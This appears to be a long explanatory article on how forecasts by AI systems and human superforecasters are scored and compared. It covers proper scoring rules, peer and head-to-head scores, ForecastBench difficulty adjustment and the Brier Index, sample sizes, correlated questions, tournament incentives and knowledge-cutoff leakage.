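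### Scoring a forecast of a number

Some questions ask for a number, such as the average US petrol price in April 2026. Forecasters answer with a probability distribution, and a good score should take into account how far off they were. The ranked probability score does this by turning the question into several yes-or-no questions, such as whether the price was above $3.50 a gallon and whether it was above $3.75. The forecast for each threshold gets an ordinary Brier score, and the ranked probability score is the sum or average of those scores.

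Suppose two forecasters each put 10% on the band from $4.00 to $4.25, where the price landed. The first put the remaining 90% between $3.75 and $4.00, and the second put it below $3.50. If they are scored on whether the price is above each of $3.50, $3.75, $4.00 and $4.25, the first is wrong only about $4.00 and has an average Brier score of 0.20. The second is wrong about three thresholds and averages 0.61. Both get the same log score, because each gave 10% to the band that contained the answer.

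With ever finer thresholds, the sum becomes an integral, the continuous ranked probability score:

∫ (F(y) − 1{y ≥ x})² dy.

In this formula, F(y) is the forecast probability that the result is no higher than y, x is the actual result, and the bracketed indicator is 1 when y is at least x and 0 otherwise. An honest forecast has the best expected score at every threshold, so it also has the best expected total. Gneiting and Raftery note that the score is in the same unit as the quantity being forecast, and that for a forecast of a single number it equals the absolute error. For example, someone who was certain of $3.90 would score 0.203 dollars.

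Scores in dollars can't be meaningfully averaged with scores in aircraft or votes, so FutureSearch rescales them in BTF-3, the successor to BTF-2. BTF-3 has 371 numeric questions and 2,015 yes-or-no questions. Each numeric question counts three times as much as a yes-or-no question in the combined score because FutureSearch considers numeric forecasts more informative. That weight is a judgment call, and it can affect close comparisons. Claude Opus 4.8 did better than GPT-6 Astra on yes-or-no questions (0.130 versus 0.137, where lower is better) but worse on numeric ones (0.135 versus 0.130).

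### Points for spikes

Metaculus uses a version of the log score for numeric questions. Any exact value of a continuous quantity has zero probability, so Metaculus takes the logarithm of the height of the forecast curve at the result. The area under the curve has to be 1, but a narrow enough curve can rise above 1.

This worked badly for questions whose answers are whole numbers, such as one about how many commercial aircraft Airbus would deliver in a month. Metaculus launched some of these questions as if any decimal were possible. Suppose a bot gives a 5% chance to exactly 60 deliveries. If it spreads that 5% evenly from 59.5 to 60.5, its probability curve is 0.05 high there. If it squeezes the 5% into a strip half as wide around 60, the curve is twice as high. When the result is 60, the log score goes up by ln 2, or 0.69, as if the bot had given the right answer twice the probability.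 Bots that did this at every whole number produced what Metaculus calls a "porcupine distribution."

The spikes were honest. Airbus can't deliver 60.4 aircraft, so a curve with spikes at whole numbers describes the possibilities better than a smooth one, and a proper score rewards it. But the bots didn't deserve the points they gained this way, because every forecaster knew the answer would be a whole number and only the bots could easily include that in their forecasts. They submitted their curves through a programming interface, while people had to shape theirs by clicking on a screen.

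Entrants in a competition on predictive uncertainty had found the same trick by April 2005. Gneiting and Raftery describe the competition and give two remedies. One is to score cumulative probabilities, as the ranked probability score does, because narrow spikes barely change the probability that the outcome falls below a given threshold. The other is to allow only values that can occur. Metaculus chose the second and converted the affected questions to a discrete form that scores the probability of each whole number, so forecasters no longer gain points just for knowing that the number of aircraft will be whole.

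Another quirk of the interface still helps bots' absolute scores. It rejects numeric forecasts that put almost no probability inside the question's range, so a bot's worst numeric forecasts never count against it. Metaculus points out that people can't enter such forecasts either.

### Choosing between Brier and log

Both scores reward honest probabilities, but they can rank two imperfect forecasters differently. Suppose two people favour the same side on ten questions and are right on nine. One says 99% every time and the other says 75%. The 99% forecaster has the better Brier score, 0.098 against 0.113, but the 75% forecaster has the better log score, −0.40 against −0.47, because the log score heavily penalises the single miss at 99%.

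The choice between the Brier score and the log score depends on how people will use the forecasts. Gneiting and Raftery describe a result by Mark Schervish that makes this precise. Each user takes a precaution when the probability of an event passes some threshold, which is low if the precaution is a small burden compared with the harm. A proper score is a weighted sum of such users' losses across all thresholds. The Brier score gives every threshold equal weight. The log score gives a threshold q a weight of 1/(q(1 − q)), so someone who acts at 1% counts about 25 times as much as someone who acts at 50%. This favours the log score for dangers worth guarding against even when they are unlikely.

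The difference between two forecasters' total log scores also measures how strongly the outcomes favor one over the other, as the logarithm of the odds. On questions with many possible answers, the log score depends only on the probability given to the answer that occurred. Gneiting and Raftery quote the statistician José Bernardo's argument that only this probability should matter when judging a scientist's conclusions. They call this debatable, and atmospheric scientists have preferred scores that give credit for near misses. For example, if the correct answer is 60 aircraft, a forecast of 59 seems better than a forecast of 20.

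The main argument for the Brier score is that no single question can ruin a forecaster's record. Under the log score, giving 0% to something that happens brings an infinite penalty, so Metaculus limits yes-or-no forecasts to between 0.1% and 99.9%. Even with that limit, if a forecaster gives 0.1% and the resolver wrongly records a Yes, the penalty is as large as for ten forecasts of 50% under the log score, compared with four under the Brier score. Automated resolvers are wrong on perhaps one question in twenty, which is a good reason to use the Brier score for large sets of questions that they settle. FutureSearch does this, while Metaculus, whose staff settle questions more carefully, bases its scores on the log score. If evaluators publish every forecast, readers can compute both scores.

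## Comparing forecasters who answered different questions

An average score ranks two forecasters fairly if they answered the same questions at the same time, but often they didn't. People forecast whatever interests them, bots miss questions when their software fails, and a model released in 2026 could not have entered a contest that closed in 2024.

### Why raw scores mislead

Suppose Carla and Dev each answer 100 questions, with none in common. An easy question might be whether a stable government will fall this week, and a hard one might be whether an evenly split parliament will pass a bill. Dev is better at both kinds, but most of his questions are hard.

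| Forecaster | Easy questions | Brier score on easy | Hard questions | Brier score on hard | Average Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carla | 80 | 0.06 | 20 | 0.25 | 0.098 |
| Dev | 20 | 0.05 | 80 | 0.20 | 0.170 |

Carla's average looks far better only because most of her questions were easy. If both had answered fifty easy and fifty hard questions, and done as well on each kind as they did here, Carla would have averaged 0.155 and Dev 0.125.

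In real tests, too, scores usually depend more on the questions than on the forecaster. In *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, question difficulty accounted for 62% of the variation in performance. *Update Slope Is Bounded by Prior Calibration* (2026) attributes 85.2% of the variation in its main set of Brier scores to the question and 0.5% to the model. Seven models are too few to estimate the 0.5% figure precisely, but a small change in the mix of questions could outweigh a real difference between models.

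The mix of questions affects rankings even when everyone answers the same ones. Paleka and colleagues imagine a set with fifty coin-flip questions and fifty about rare events that each have a 5% chance. A forecaster who predicts the rare events perfectly but does no better than chance on the coin flips has an average Brier score of about 0.125. Another has no special knowledge of the rare events but improves from 0.25 to 0.15 on the coin flips, and averages about 0.10. Lower scores are better, so the second forecaster ranks higher, though someone worried about rare disasters would prefer the first.

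The cleanest way to control for question difficulty is to compare forecasters only on questions they all answered. FutureSearch runs each new version of its system on the same questions as the old one and subtracts the scores question by question. Some of the comparisons people most want can't be made this way. For example, the superforecasters in ForecastBench made their forecasts in July 2024, and GPT-4.5 came out in February 2025, so they have no questions in common.

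### Peer scores

A simple correction is to subtract the average score of everyone who answered a question from each forecaster's score on it, as *Evolving with Open Worlds* (2026) does with Brier scores. Metaculus uses a similar peer score, which is 100 times the average difference between a forecaster's log score and each other forecaster's log score on the same question.

Suppose three people give an event probabilities of 80%, 60% and 30%, and it happens. Their log scores are −0.22, −0.51 and −1.20. The first person is ahead of the other two by 0.29 and 0.98, an average of 0.634, which is multiplied by 100 to give a peer score of 63.4. The others get 20.3 and −83.7. Peer scores on a single question always add up to zero. If a surprising outcome lowers everyone's log score by the same amount, their peer scores don't change.

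Peer scores depend on the opponents. An 80% forecast for an event that happens earns 98 points against a single opponent who said 30%, but only 6.5 against one who said 75%. In the Metaculus results for spring 2026, the GPT-5.1 bot averaged 11.3 against the other in-house bots, and the tournament winner, GreeneiBot2, averaged 18.9 against the full field of 173. The difference between these averages means little because the bots faced different fields. Peer scores from different questions are comparable only if the opponents were about equally good on all the questions.

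Metaculus ranks bots by the sum of their peer scores, and a skipped question adds nothing to the total. This keeps a bot from winning through luck on a handful of questions. FutureSearch's bot answered 51 questions and finished 41st, although its average score would have put it in the top five. Ranking by total can also put a worse forecaster ahead. For example, Preseen-Chestnut averaged 18.3 but finished behind manticAI, which averaged 16.0 and answered more questions.

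The same question can be easier for a forecaster who answers later, because more news is available by then. For its bot tournaments, Metaculus therefore uses "spot" scores, which count only the forecast that stands at one set time.

### Head-to-head scores and the GPT-4o anchor

To compare two forecasters, Metaculus uses the head-to-head score, 100 × ln(p₁/p₂), where p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities they gave the actual outcome. The OpenAI filing question resolved No, so the forecasters who said 5% and 60% had given the actual outcome 95% and 40%. The first scores 100 × ln(0.95/0.40) = 86.5, and the second scores −86.5.

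An average head-to-head score of 10 means that the first forecaster typically gave the actual outcome about 10.5% more probability than the second did, because e^0.1 is about 1.105. The Pros' lead of 1.25 over the best bots in spring 2026 means that the Pros typically gave the actual outcome about 1.3% more probability.

Head-to-head scores can also compare forecasters who answered no questions in common. Suppose model A beats GPT-4o by 10 points on questions from 2025, and model B beats model A by 5 points on questions from 2026. Adding the two margins gives an estimate that model B is about 15 points better than GPT-4o. The sum would be exact if all three had answered the same questions, since ln(p₁/p₂) + ln(p₂/p₃) = ln(p₁/p₃).

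Metaculus uses this idea for its running model leaderboard. It compares its in-house bots head-to-head on most open Metaculus questions and turns the results into one skill score per model. Metaculus sets GPT-4o's score to zero because that model had made the most forecasts as of February 2025. The zero point is arbitrary and doesn't affect the gaps between models.

Comparisons through intermediate models are reliable only if those models stay equally good, but a model's forecasts tend to worsen as its training data go out of date. Metaculus therefore counts only the forecasts from a model's first year. This reduces the problem but requires more links between GPT-4o and the newest models, and each link adds error. If every link had an independent standard error of 2 points, a chain of four links would have a standard error of 4 points.

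The human baselines on the same graph use all questions that both humans and bots have answered since the first model started. Each baseline is a running average, so it can change as new questions resolve.

### Fixed effects in ForecastBench

ForecastBench began with plain Brier scores, which worked while everyone answered the same questions. Its operator, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), later needed to compare models from different years. Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, in *How well can large language models predict the future?*, describe the replacement, a difficulty-adjusted Brier score. For questions that come from data series, FRI estimates difficulty with a two-way fixed effects model:

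score = forecaster effect + question effect + error.

The question effect is higher for harder questions, and the forecaster effect is lower for better forecasters. A computer finds the values of these effects that together best fit all the recorded scores.

For example, suppose a third forecaster, Eli, answers all 200 of Carla's and Dev's questions. Eli averages 0.07 on easy questions and 0.24 on hard ones, or 0.104 on Carla's set and 0.206 on Dev's. Carla scored 0.098 on her set, 0.006 better than Eli, and Dev scored 0.170 on his set, 0.036 better than Eli. Under the model, Dev is therefore ahead of Carla by 0.030, although Carla's raw score was better by 0.072.

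Without Eli, the statistical model could not separate skill from difficulty. Carla might have scored well because she was good or because her questions were easy. In ForecastBench, other AI models provide the link that Eli provides here. Bastani and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison of GPT-4.5 with the superforecasters relied entirely on these intermediate models.

The fixed effects model assigns each question a single difficulty for all forecasters, which may be wrong. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*, from a company that sells superforecasters' services, points out that the superforecasters answered the data-series questions without preparation in 2024. AI developers have since been able to study the question types and data sources and tune their systems to them. If that preparation makes the questions easier for newer systems, the model will count the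 benefit as forecasting skill.

### Using the market price to measure difficulty

For questions from prediction markets and forecasting platforms, FRI uses a different measure of difficulty on its main leaderboard, where systems may use search and other tools. A question's difficulty is the Brier score of the market price on the day the forecasts were due. If the price was 20% and the event didn't happen, the difficulty is 0.04. A forecaster who said 10% has a Brier score of 0.01 and an adjusted score of 0.01 − 0.04 = −0.03. If the event had happened, the adjusted score would have been 0.81 − 0.64 = +0.17. Lower adjusted scores are better, and a forecaster who exactly matched the price gets zero.

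This removes the need for a chain of models, since each forecaster is compared with the market of the time. It also keeps old results stable. In *The Copier Line*, a forum analysis of the scoring code and data, Dominus (2026) checked 2,987 market questions over five days in August. None of their difficulty values changed on the main leaderboard, but all of them changed on FRI's other leaderboard, for models without tools, where FRI uses fixed effects to estimate the difficulty of market questions too.

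Scoring forecasters against the market works only if the market is an equally good reference for every question. If markets get more accurate as more money enters them, a forecaster whose skill never changes will seem to get worse. Accuracy may also vary by platform, since some don't use real money.

FRI also gives forecasters a price that is ten days older than the one it scores them against. Dominus found that the older price had a Brier score of 0.0843, compared with 0.0767 for the newer one. A forecaster who copied the supplied price would therefore score about +0.008, slightly worse than zero.

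### The Brier Index

In March 2026, FRI began to convert its adjusted scores to a scale from 0 to 100. Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds, in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, define the Brier Index as

(1 − √Brier score) × 100.

On this index, perfect foresight scores 100 and always saying 50% scores 50. A forecaster who gave 70% to everything that happened and 30% to everything that didn't would score 70, so a score of 70 doesn't mean that 70% of the forecasts were right.

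Kučinskas and colleagues first described the index as strictly proper, then corrected this after readers objected. On a single question, the index depends only on the absolute error, which rewards forecasters for reporting more extreme probabilities than they believe. This incentive fades quickly as questions are added. With ten independent questions that each have a 70% chance of resolving yes, the best report is very close to 70%.

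Taking the square root of one average can't change which forecaster ranks higher, but averaging two indexes can. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* averages a market index and a data-series index for its overall result. Suppose one forecaster has Brier scores of 0.04 and 0.16 on the two halves, and another has 0.09 and 0.105. The second has the better average Brier score, 0.0975 against 0.10. But the first has the better average index, because its indexes of 80 and 60 average 70, against 68.8 for the second.

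### How an old forecast gets a new score

Dominus traced the cause of a drop in the superforecasters' index on market questions, which fell from 80.3 in April 2026 to 75.6 in August even though they had made their forecasts in July 2024.

By August, 57 of the superforecasters' market questions had settled. Their Brier score on these was 0.0830 and the market's was 0.1003, so their adjusted score was −0.0173. A negative number has no real square root, so FRI first adds an anchor, the average difficulty of all settled market questions on the leaderboard. In August this was 0.0769. The rest of the calculation is

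0.0769 − 0.0173 = 0.0596, and (1 − √0.0596) × 100 ≈ 75.6.

In April the anchor was about 0.0561. More questions settled over the next four months, and the market's average error rose by 37%. The superforecasters' adjusted score stayed the same, but FRI was now adding it to a larger anchor. The score of a forecaster who had matched the market exactly would also have dropped, from 76.3 to 72.3.

Gaps between forecasters also change. The superforecasters' lead over the market price shrank from 4.0 index points to 3.3, although neither's forecasts changed. In April, Good Judgment converted the index values for the superforecasters and the best AI system back into adjusted Brier scores of 0.039 and 0.059, and concluded that the AI's error was about 50% larger. With the August anchor, those scores would be about 0.060 and 0.079, making the AI's error 33% larger.

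The index values for an uninformed guess and a perfect forecast also change. Epoch AI, a research group that republishes the leaderboard, gives them as 50 and 100. But someone who had said 50% on all 57 of the superforecasters' questions would have an August index of 52.4, because those questions were harder than average. Perfect forecasts on them would give an adjusted score of 0 − 0.1003 + 0.0769, which is below zero, so the index would be undefined. The adjusted score is safer to quote across dates than the index.

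### Which method recovers the true ranking

FRI tested several methods in a simulation, where it could compare each method's ranking of forecasters with the true ranking. According to Dominus, the difficulty-adjusted Brier score had a rank correlation of 0.91 with the true ranking, where 1 would be a perfect match. The correlation was 0.81 for the peer score, 0.78 for a version of the Brier score relative to a reference forecast, and 0.64 for the raw Brier score.

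One likely reason for the peer score's lower figure is that it treats a lead over weak opponents the same as a lead over strong ones, while a fixed effects model also estimates how good the opponents are. FRI's simulation included less favorable cases, in which the market and the forecasters found different questions hard. But FRI was testing its own method, and a simulation can't show how much real forecasters' skill varies from one kind of question to another.

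### When skill varies with difficulty

All these corrections can fail if a forecaster's advantage depends on how hard the question is. Suppose Carla and Dev are equally good, both matching Eli on easy questions and beating Eli by 0.04 on hard ones. Dev, with 80 hard questions, averages 0.032 better than Eli, while Carla, with 20, averages only 0.008 better. Dev therefore appears 0.024 better than Carla, a gap larger than the superforecasters' lead over the market.

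Dominus found this pattern in ForecastBench. When the market's Brier score on a question was 0.10 higher, the average forecaster's was only about 0.067 higher. Some of this could be luck, since a less confident forecaster scores better than a confident market that turns out wrong. So Dominus also sorted 423,396 forecasts by how close the market price was to 50%, which doesn't depend on the outcome. The average forecaster still did best relative to the market when the price was closest to 50%. This relative score differed by 0.035 between the groups closest to and farthest from 50%, or by 0.013 among the 90 entries that could not be shown to be worse than the market.

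Reweighting the superforecasters' questions by market price to match the full pool changed their adjusted score only slightly, from −0.0173 to −0.0179. But market price is a crude measure of difficulty, and half of all the questions fell into a single group, those with prices within five points of 0% or 100%.

*Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction* (2023) mentions more elaborate corrections, ranging from z-scores to item response theory. A z-score divides a forecaster's distance from the average score on a question by the spread of scores on that question. Item response theory, which comes from educational testing, can also estimate how well each question separates strong forecasters from weak ones, but this means estimating more parameters from the same data.

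A simpler method, which *Update Slope Is Bounded by Prior Calibration* recommends, is to report results separately for each kind of question. *Evolving with Open Worlds* sorts questions into easy, medium and hard by how uncertain the combined forecast was. In the first version of the Carla and Dev example, separate results would show Dev ahead by 0.01 on easy questions and 0.05 on hard ones, and readers could decide which kind they cared about.

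None of this fully replaces having forecasters answer the same questions. In *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (July 2026), the Forecasting Research Institute acknowledges that its extrapolation from 2024 grows less reliable with time. It planned a new superforecaster round for autumn 2026. Metaculus can already compare its Pros with the bots on questions both have answered, without estimating difficulty.

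## How large a record must be and whose record it is

Even when two forecasters answer the same questions, the one with the better score may just have been luckier. Ruling that out usually takes several hundred questions.

### Paired differences and the bootstrap

A paired comparison averages the question-by-question differences between two forecasters' scores. This removes swings that affect both, such as when both give an event a 5% chance, it happens, and each gets a Brier score of about 0.90.

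That average still depends partly on luck, and FutureSearch measures how much with a method called the bootstrap. If two systems have forecast the same 1,810 questions, a program draws 1,810 questions at random from that list, returning each one before the next draw, so some come up several times and others never. It averages the score differences in this new set, then repeats this thousands of times. The range that holds the middle 95% of those averages is a 95% confidence interval. If it excludes zero, luck is an unlikely explanation for the lead.

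Pairing can reveal a lead that separate scores don't show. On BTF-3, FutureSearch scores its own system at 0.116 (interval 0.109 to 0.123) and Claude Opus 5 at 0.120 (interval 0.113 to 0.128). The intervals mostly overlap, but the paired difference is about 0.005. If the systems were equally good, a gap that large would occur by chance less than once in a thousand tries.

### How many questions a lead needs

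In an earlier comparison, FutureSearch reported that its system led the best single model by 0.010, with an interval of about ±0.003 on 1,810 shared questions. Such an interval extends about 1.96 standard errors each way, and the standard error is the spread (standard deviation) of the per-question differences divided by the square root of the number of questions. The spread is therefore about

(0.003 / 1.96) × √1,810 ≈ 0.065.

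The standard deviation, 0.065, is more than six times the lead of 0.010. The Metaculus Pros shared 99 questions with the bots in spring 2026. A 95% interval from that many questions would be ±1.96 × 0.065 / √99, or about ±0.013, so the interval around a measured lead of 0.010 would include zero.

To have an 80% chance of detecting a lead, a tester needs it to be about 2.8 standard errors: 1.96 to exclude zero, and another 0.84 in case luck favours the weaker system. For a true lead of 0.010, the number of questions needed is

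(2.8 × 0.065 / 0.010)² ≈ 330.

Halving the lead quadruples the number of questions needed, so detecting a lead of 0.005 takes about 1,300 questions. Detecting a lead of 0.003, the measured gap between Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-6 Astra, takes about 3,700. FutureSearch can't separate those two models with 2,386 questions. Without pairing, detecting even the 0.010 lead would take nearly 5,000 questions for each system.

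These numbers are approximate, because the spread differs from pair to pair. Two systems that reason alike tend to make the same mistakes, so their differences vary less than those between people and bots. By the same method, confirming the Pros' small lead over the bots in spring 2026 would take about 1,650 questions.

Small samples can also miss a forecaster's rare, large mistakes. When FutureSearch ran Claude Opus 4.8 in two scaffolds, the one with the worse average had the better score on 51% of questions, but its bad misses were larger. In a 2024 Metaculus tournament, one bot gave a 1% chance that a song or artist called "Rockstar" would win a music award, which then happened. The bot lost 383 points on that question and ranked 40th among the bots. The Pros hadn't answered the question, so it didn't count when each bot was compared with them, and the same bot ranked first in that comparison.

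The bootstrap can't allow for misses that haven't happened yet. Metaculus' *Comparing Forecasting Track Records for AI Benchmarking* gives the example of a bot with only five questions' worth of scores. The bootstrap put the bot's average lead over the Pros between −4 and 10 points. A t-test, which allows more for small samples, put it between −115 and 130. Metaculus chose the t-test as its standard method.

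### When one event settles many questions

All these calculations assume that the questions are independent. But one election might settle twenty questions about taxes, appointments and treaties, and a forecaster who was right about the election would do well on all twenty. If the score differences on m questions have a correlation of r with each other, the questions are worth only

m / (1 + (m − 1)r)

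independent ones. Twenty questions are worth about four if r is 0.2, and one if r is 1. If a set of 100 questions consisted of five such groups with a correlation of 0.2, it would be worth about 21 independent questions, and the ±0.013 interval would widen to about ±0.028.

Metaculus gives related questions less weight. One group asked which of 15 countries would confirm infections with a strain of mpox before 2025. The disease would either spread to many of them or stay contained, so the group should count as more than one question but fewer than 15. For N logically related questions, such as whether a number will exceed 0, 1 or 2, Metaculus proposed giving each a weight of log₂(N + 1)/(N + 1). Three questions then count as 1.5 in total. Twenty count as about 4.2, which is close to the total you would get by assuming a correlation of 0.2. A question gets a weight of ½ the second time it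 is asked and ⅓ the third time.

The weights also replace the number of questions in the t-test, which widens the interval. The weighting changed the September 2024 standings considerably. One bot rose from 13th to 6th because its three bad forecasts about geomagnetic storms counted as 1.5 forecasts. Another fell from 18th to 36th, although it had answered more than 100 questions.

Deciding how closely two questions are related often takes judgment, so Metaculus planned to set the weights when questions open, before anyone knows which forecasters they will favour. Weights can't fully correct for an event like a pandemic, which can affect nearly every question in a season. FutureSearch's interval of ±0.003 doesn't account for such shared effects, because it is calculated as if the questions were independent. FutureSearch dates all the current BTF-3 questions to late April or May 2026, so the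 interval doesn't show how the systems would compare in a different year, and adding questions from the same months wouldn't change that.

### Picking the best of hundreds

If someone tosses 100 fair coins five times each, about three will land heads every time. Metaculus uses this example to explain why testing every bot separately will eventually make a mediocre one look excellent. The best score in a large field also tends to overstate the forecaster's skill. If 100 equally good bots answered 99 questions, and the differences between each pair had the spread calculated above, the top bot would beat the average by about 0.012 through luck alone, which is more than FutureSearch's lead.

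In August 2026, Dominus tested 527 ForecastBench entries against the market price, and 442 were significantly worse. Only the superforecaster median and a system from the company Cassi were significantly better on an ordinary test. But 90 entries weren't clearly worse than the price, and even if none of those had any real advantage, about two would have passed by luck. After a correction that requires stronger evidence as the number of tests grows, no entry was significantly better than the market.

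Dominus argues that the superforecasters and Cassi can be judged without the correction because other people had already singled them out. This is reasonable for the superforecasters, who were the human baseline from the start. It is less convincing for Cassi, because the Forecasting Research Institute singled it out in July for ranking above the superforecasters on this same leaderboard. Cassi's forecasts on questions that settled later would be a fairer test.

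The remedy is to choose forecasters using one set of questions and test them on another. Metaculus picks its team of top bots using only questions that the Pros didn't answer, then compares that team with the Pros once, on the questions both answered.

### Systems that change faster than their records grow

A record helps predict future accuracy only if much the same forecaster will make the next forecasts, and AI forecasters often change. FutureSearch's lead over Claude Opus 4.8 has grown from 0.010 to 0.016 since its earlier comparison. The question set changed between the two comparisons, but FutureSearch's system apparently changed too, and now draws on runs of Claude Opus 5.

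Bots can change during a season, too. Metaculus (2026) invites developers to enter an early version and improve it during the tournament. It asks them not to test changes on open or upcoming questions, since tuning a bot to those would bring human judgment into the forecasts. A bot's score for the season may therefore combine results from several versions that are no longer in use.

A forecasting record also describes the scaffold the model ran in, so the model's name alone doesn't identify whose record it is. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026) estimates that a good scaffold improves forecasts about as much as nine months of progress in the underlying models. The effect depends on the model. When FutureSearch moved GPT-5.5 from its own scaffold to one from the model's developer, the score improved by 0.009 at about four times the cost. The same kind of change made no significant difference to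 Claude Opus 4.8 at a comparable effort setting.

A ten-year record of one system may never exist. Once a developer withdraws a model, nobody outside the company can run it on new questions unless its weights are public. Even a model that stays available can't build a long record on the Metaculus model leaderboard, which has a one-year limit.

### What can last

A test procedure can stay in use after the models it first tested have been replaced. In spring 2026, Metaculus ran 65 bots with one prompt, which it has kept nearly the same since 2024. Each bot's record is short, but together the records show how forecasts improve when only the model changes. They could understate that improvement, though, because a prompt written for 2024 models may not get the best forecasts from later ones.

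Keeping an old bot in the contest gives a fixed point for comparison. A simple bot running GPT-4o finished 4th in its first season, 17th in its second and 44th (second to last) in its third, according to Metaculus' *Q1 AI Benchmarking Results*. Metaculus takes this as a sign that other bots were improving. Single-season ranks are noisy, and GPT-4o's training data were getting older, so the drop probably overstates how much they improved.

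ForecastBench publishes each team's forecasts one day after submission, according to Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds in *Put your AI forecaster to the test on ForecastBench*. After that, a team can't change a forecast or quietly drop it, and anyone can score it years later, even if the model no longer exists. Outsiders can also check the published results, as Dominus did.

A team's record can continue even if it replaces every part of its bot. Metaculus' *AI Forecasting Benchmark* lists pgodzinai, GreeneiBot2 and manticAI among the top five prize winners in late 2024. In spring 2026 these three finished 7th, 1st and 4th out of 173. If ranks were pure luck, the chance of at least three of the five reaching the top ten would be below one in 500. This is good evidence that some teams are consistently better at building forecasters, but it doesn't guarantee that their next version will work.

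Human comparisons also need to be repeated. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* (2026) objects that ForecastBench compares improving AI systems with a fixed human baseline, because its 39 superforecasters answered only once, in 2024. Metaculus asks its Pros about 100 new questions in each tournament, so every generation of bots has a current human comparison.

### The long records of individual people

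One season gives little evidence of how the best forecasters rank among themselves. In spring 2026, the highest-scoring Pro averaged 25.3 peer points (interval 18.9 to 31.7), and the lowest-scoring Pro averaged 18.6 (interval 10.5 to 26.6). But a person can keep forecasting for decades. At 100 questions a season and three seasons a year, a Pro would answer 3,000 questions in ten years, which would narrow an interval of ±6.4 to about ±1.2.

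A bot that answers 400 questions a season would reach 3,000 in two and a half years. The person's record would still be better evidence of skill under varied conditions, because ten years include several elections and probably a recession or two. But people change too, and if a forecaster starts consulting a language model, their earlier results may no longer describe them well.

Long human records also have a selection problem. The Good Judgment Project, the tournament team that first named superforecasters, gave that status to its top 2%, and some of them must have been lucky. Their scores after selection are better evidence than the scores that earned them the title. Forecasters can also choose which results to publicise, as Sempere and Lawsen (2021) point out in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, so readers need to see every contest a forecaster entered. FutureSearch,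 for example, lists its rank in 13 consecutive MiniBench rounds, including three first places and a low of 17th.

### Entering many variants

A developer who enters twenty slightly different bots has twenty chances to get lucky and can then advertise the best result. Developers have good reasons to compare designs by entering several bots, but readers need to know how many they entered. For example, FutureSearch reports only its best-ranked bot on ForecastBench.

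Metaculus limits each person or team to one bot in its main bot tournaments. Under its general competition rules, it voids all of a person's entries if they enter more than once, including under other names or email addresses. Organisers who want teams to experiment can set a looser limit. The European weather centre ECMWF allows up to three models per team in its AI forecasting contest (*Submitting Forecasts*). If a contest has no limit, a team can name its main entry in advance.

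### Extreme forecasts when only the top places pay

A prize for first place can remove the incentive for honesty that a proper score creates. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of two forecasters who believe an event has an 80% and a 90% chance of happening, respectively. If both report honestly, the first wins only if the event doesn't happen, which she thinks has a 20% chance. If she instead reports a number above 90%, she wins if it happens, which she thinks has an 80% chance.

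The winner of a 2017 contest to predict US college basketball games said he had modelled his competitors' likely entries as well as the games, then searched for the submission most likely to win a prize.

Witkowski and colleagues prove that no rule that picks a winner without chance can always make honesty strictly the best choice. They propose a lottery in which a forecaster's chance of winning rises with the gap between their own score and the average of the others' scores. For two people, the first person's chance is

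½ × (1 + her score − the other's score),

where each score is one minus the Brier score. In the example, honesty gives her a 48.5% chance of winning if the event happens and 58.5% if it doesn't. Since she thinks the event is 80% likely, she expects to win 50.5% of the time. Reporting 95% would lower that to 49.4%.

The drawback is that the better forecaster wins barely more often than chance. With many questions, the organiser can hold a separate lottery for each and give the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. As the number of questions grows, the most accurate forecaster becomes almost certain to win the prize. Forecasters still do best by reporting honestly, as long as news about one question doesn't change their beliefs about the others.

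Lotteries don't remove every incentive to exaggerate. Sempere and Lawsen note that a forecaster may care more about being known as the best than about the money. They also warn that forecasters have little reason to work hard if they earn only a few extra tickets for a much better forecast.

Metaculus's squared peer scores are a compromise that spreads the prize money over many entrants. In *New Tournament Scoring*, Sylvain applied several rules to past tournaments and found that the best forecaster would have received an average of 21% of the prize money under squared peer scores, compared with 41% under the previous rule. This makes gambling on first place less attractive but doesn't entirely remove the incentive.

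### Betting a whole record on one event

Correlated questions make gambling easier. Paleka and colleagues give the example of a forecaster in September 2024 who assumes that one candidate will win the US presidential election and bases every 2025 forecast on that assumption. If the guess is right, the forecaster may beat everyone who allowed for both results.

In one example, a hidden fair coin decides whether all the later coins land heads two thirds or one third of the time. An honest forecaster gives each later coin a 50% chance of heads and expects a log score of −0.69 per toss. Someone who always says two thirds expects −0.64 if the later coins favour heads and −0.87 if they favour tails, which averages about −0.75, worse than the honest forecaster's score. But if one entrant always says two thirds and another always says one third, one of them will almost certainly beat the honest forecaster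 over a long series.

Paleka and colleagues recommend testing forecasters over several separate periods, with different starting dates and questions, so that each big event affects only one period. A gambler with an even chance of guessing right in each period would succeed in three out of three only one time in eight. No one has proved that current models gamble like this, but developers who keep the best-scoring version could unintentionally select for gambling.

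### Tuning to a retrodiction benchmark

A developer who tests many versions on the same settled questions will keep some changes that only happened to suit those questions. If fifty equally good versions differed as much as the two systems in the sample-size example, the top scorer would appear to beat the average by about 0.010 on 99 questions but only about 0.002 on 1,810. A large benchmark therefore makes false gains smaller, but they can still add up over many changes.

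Developers can keep a separate set of questions for a final check, but the set loses its value if they use it repeatedly, so new questions are safer. FutureSearch acknowledges that a team can overfit its own benchmark and treats live tournaments run by others as the real test. Its system leads BTF-3 and came second of 284 in Metaculus's summer 2026 bot tournament, but its best bot is only 32nd of 588 on ForecastBench. Overfitting could explain some of that gap, but so could the different mix of questions. The strong result in the live tournament suggests that most of the system's skill is real.

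## When the model learned the outcome in training

Overfitting a retrodiction benchmark takes many attempts, but a model can get an undeservedly high score on its first attempt if its training data included the outcomes. Testers usually guard against this by asking only about events after the model's stated knowledge cutoff, though that date is approximate.

### Why stated cutoffs are unreliable

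Developers publish cutoffs to warn users that a model's answers may be out of date. Paleka and colleagues point out that a cutoff doesn't guarantee the model saw nothing later, and that some developers, such as Mistral, don't publish one. A single date can also hide two stages of training. *Lookahead Bias in Pretrained Language Models* (Sarkar and Vafa, 2024) gives two dates for Meta's Llama 2, September 2022 for the general text it first learned from and July 2023 for the material Meta later used to tune it, so events from early 2023 fall between the two.

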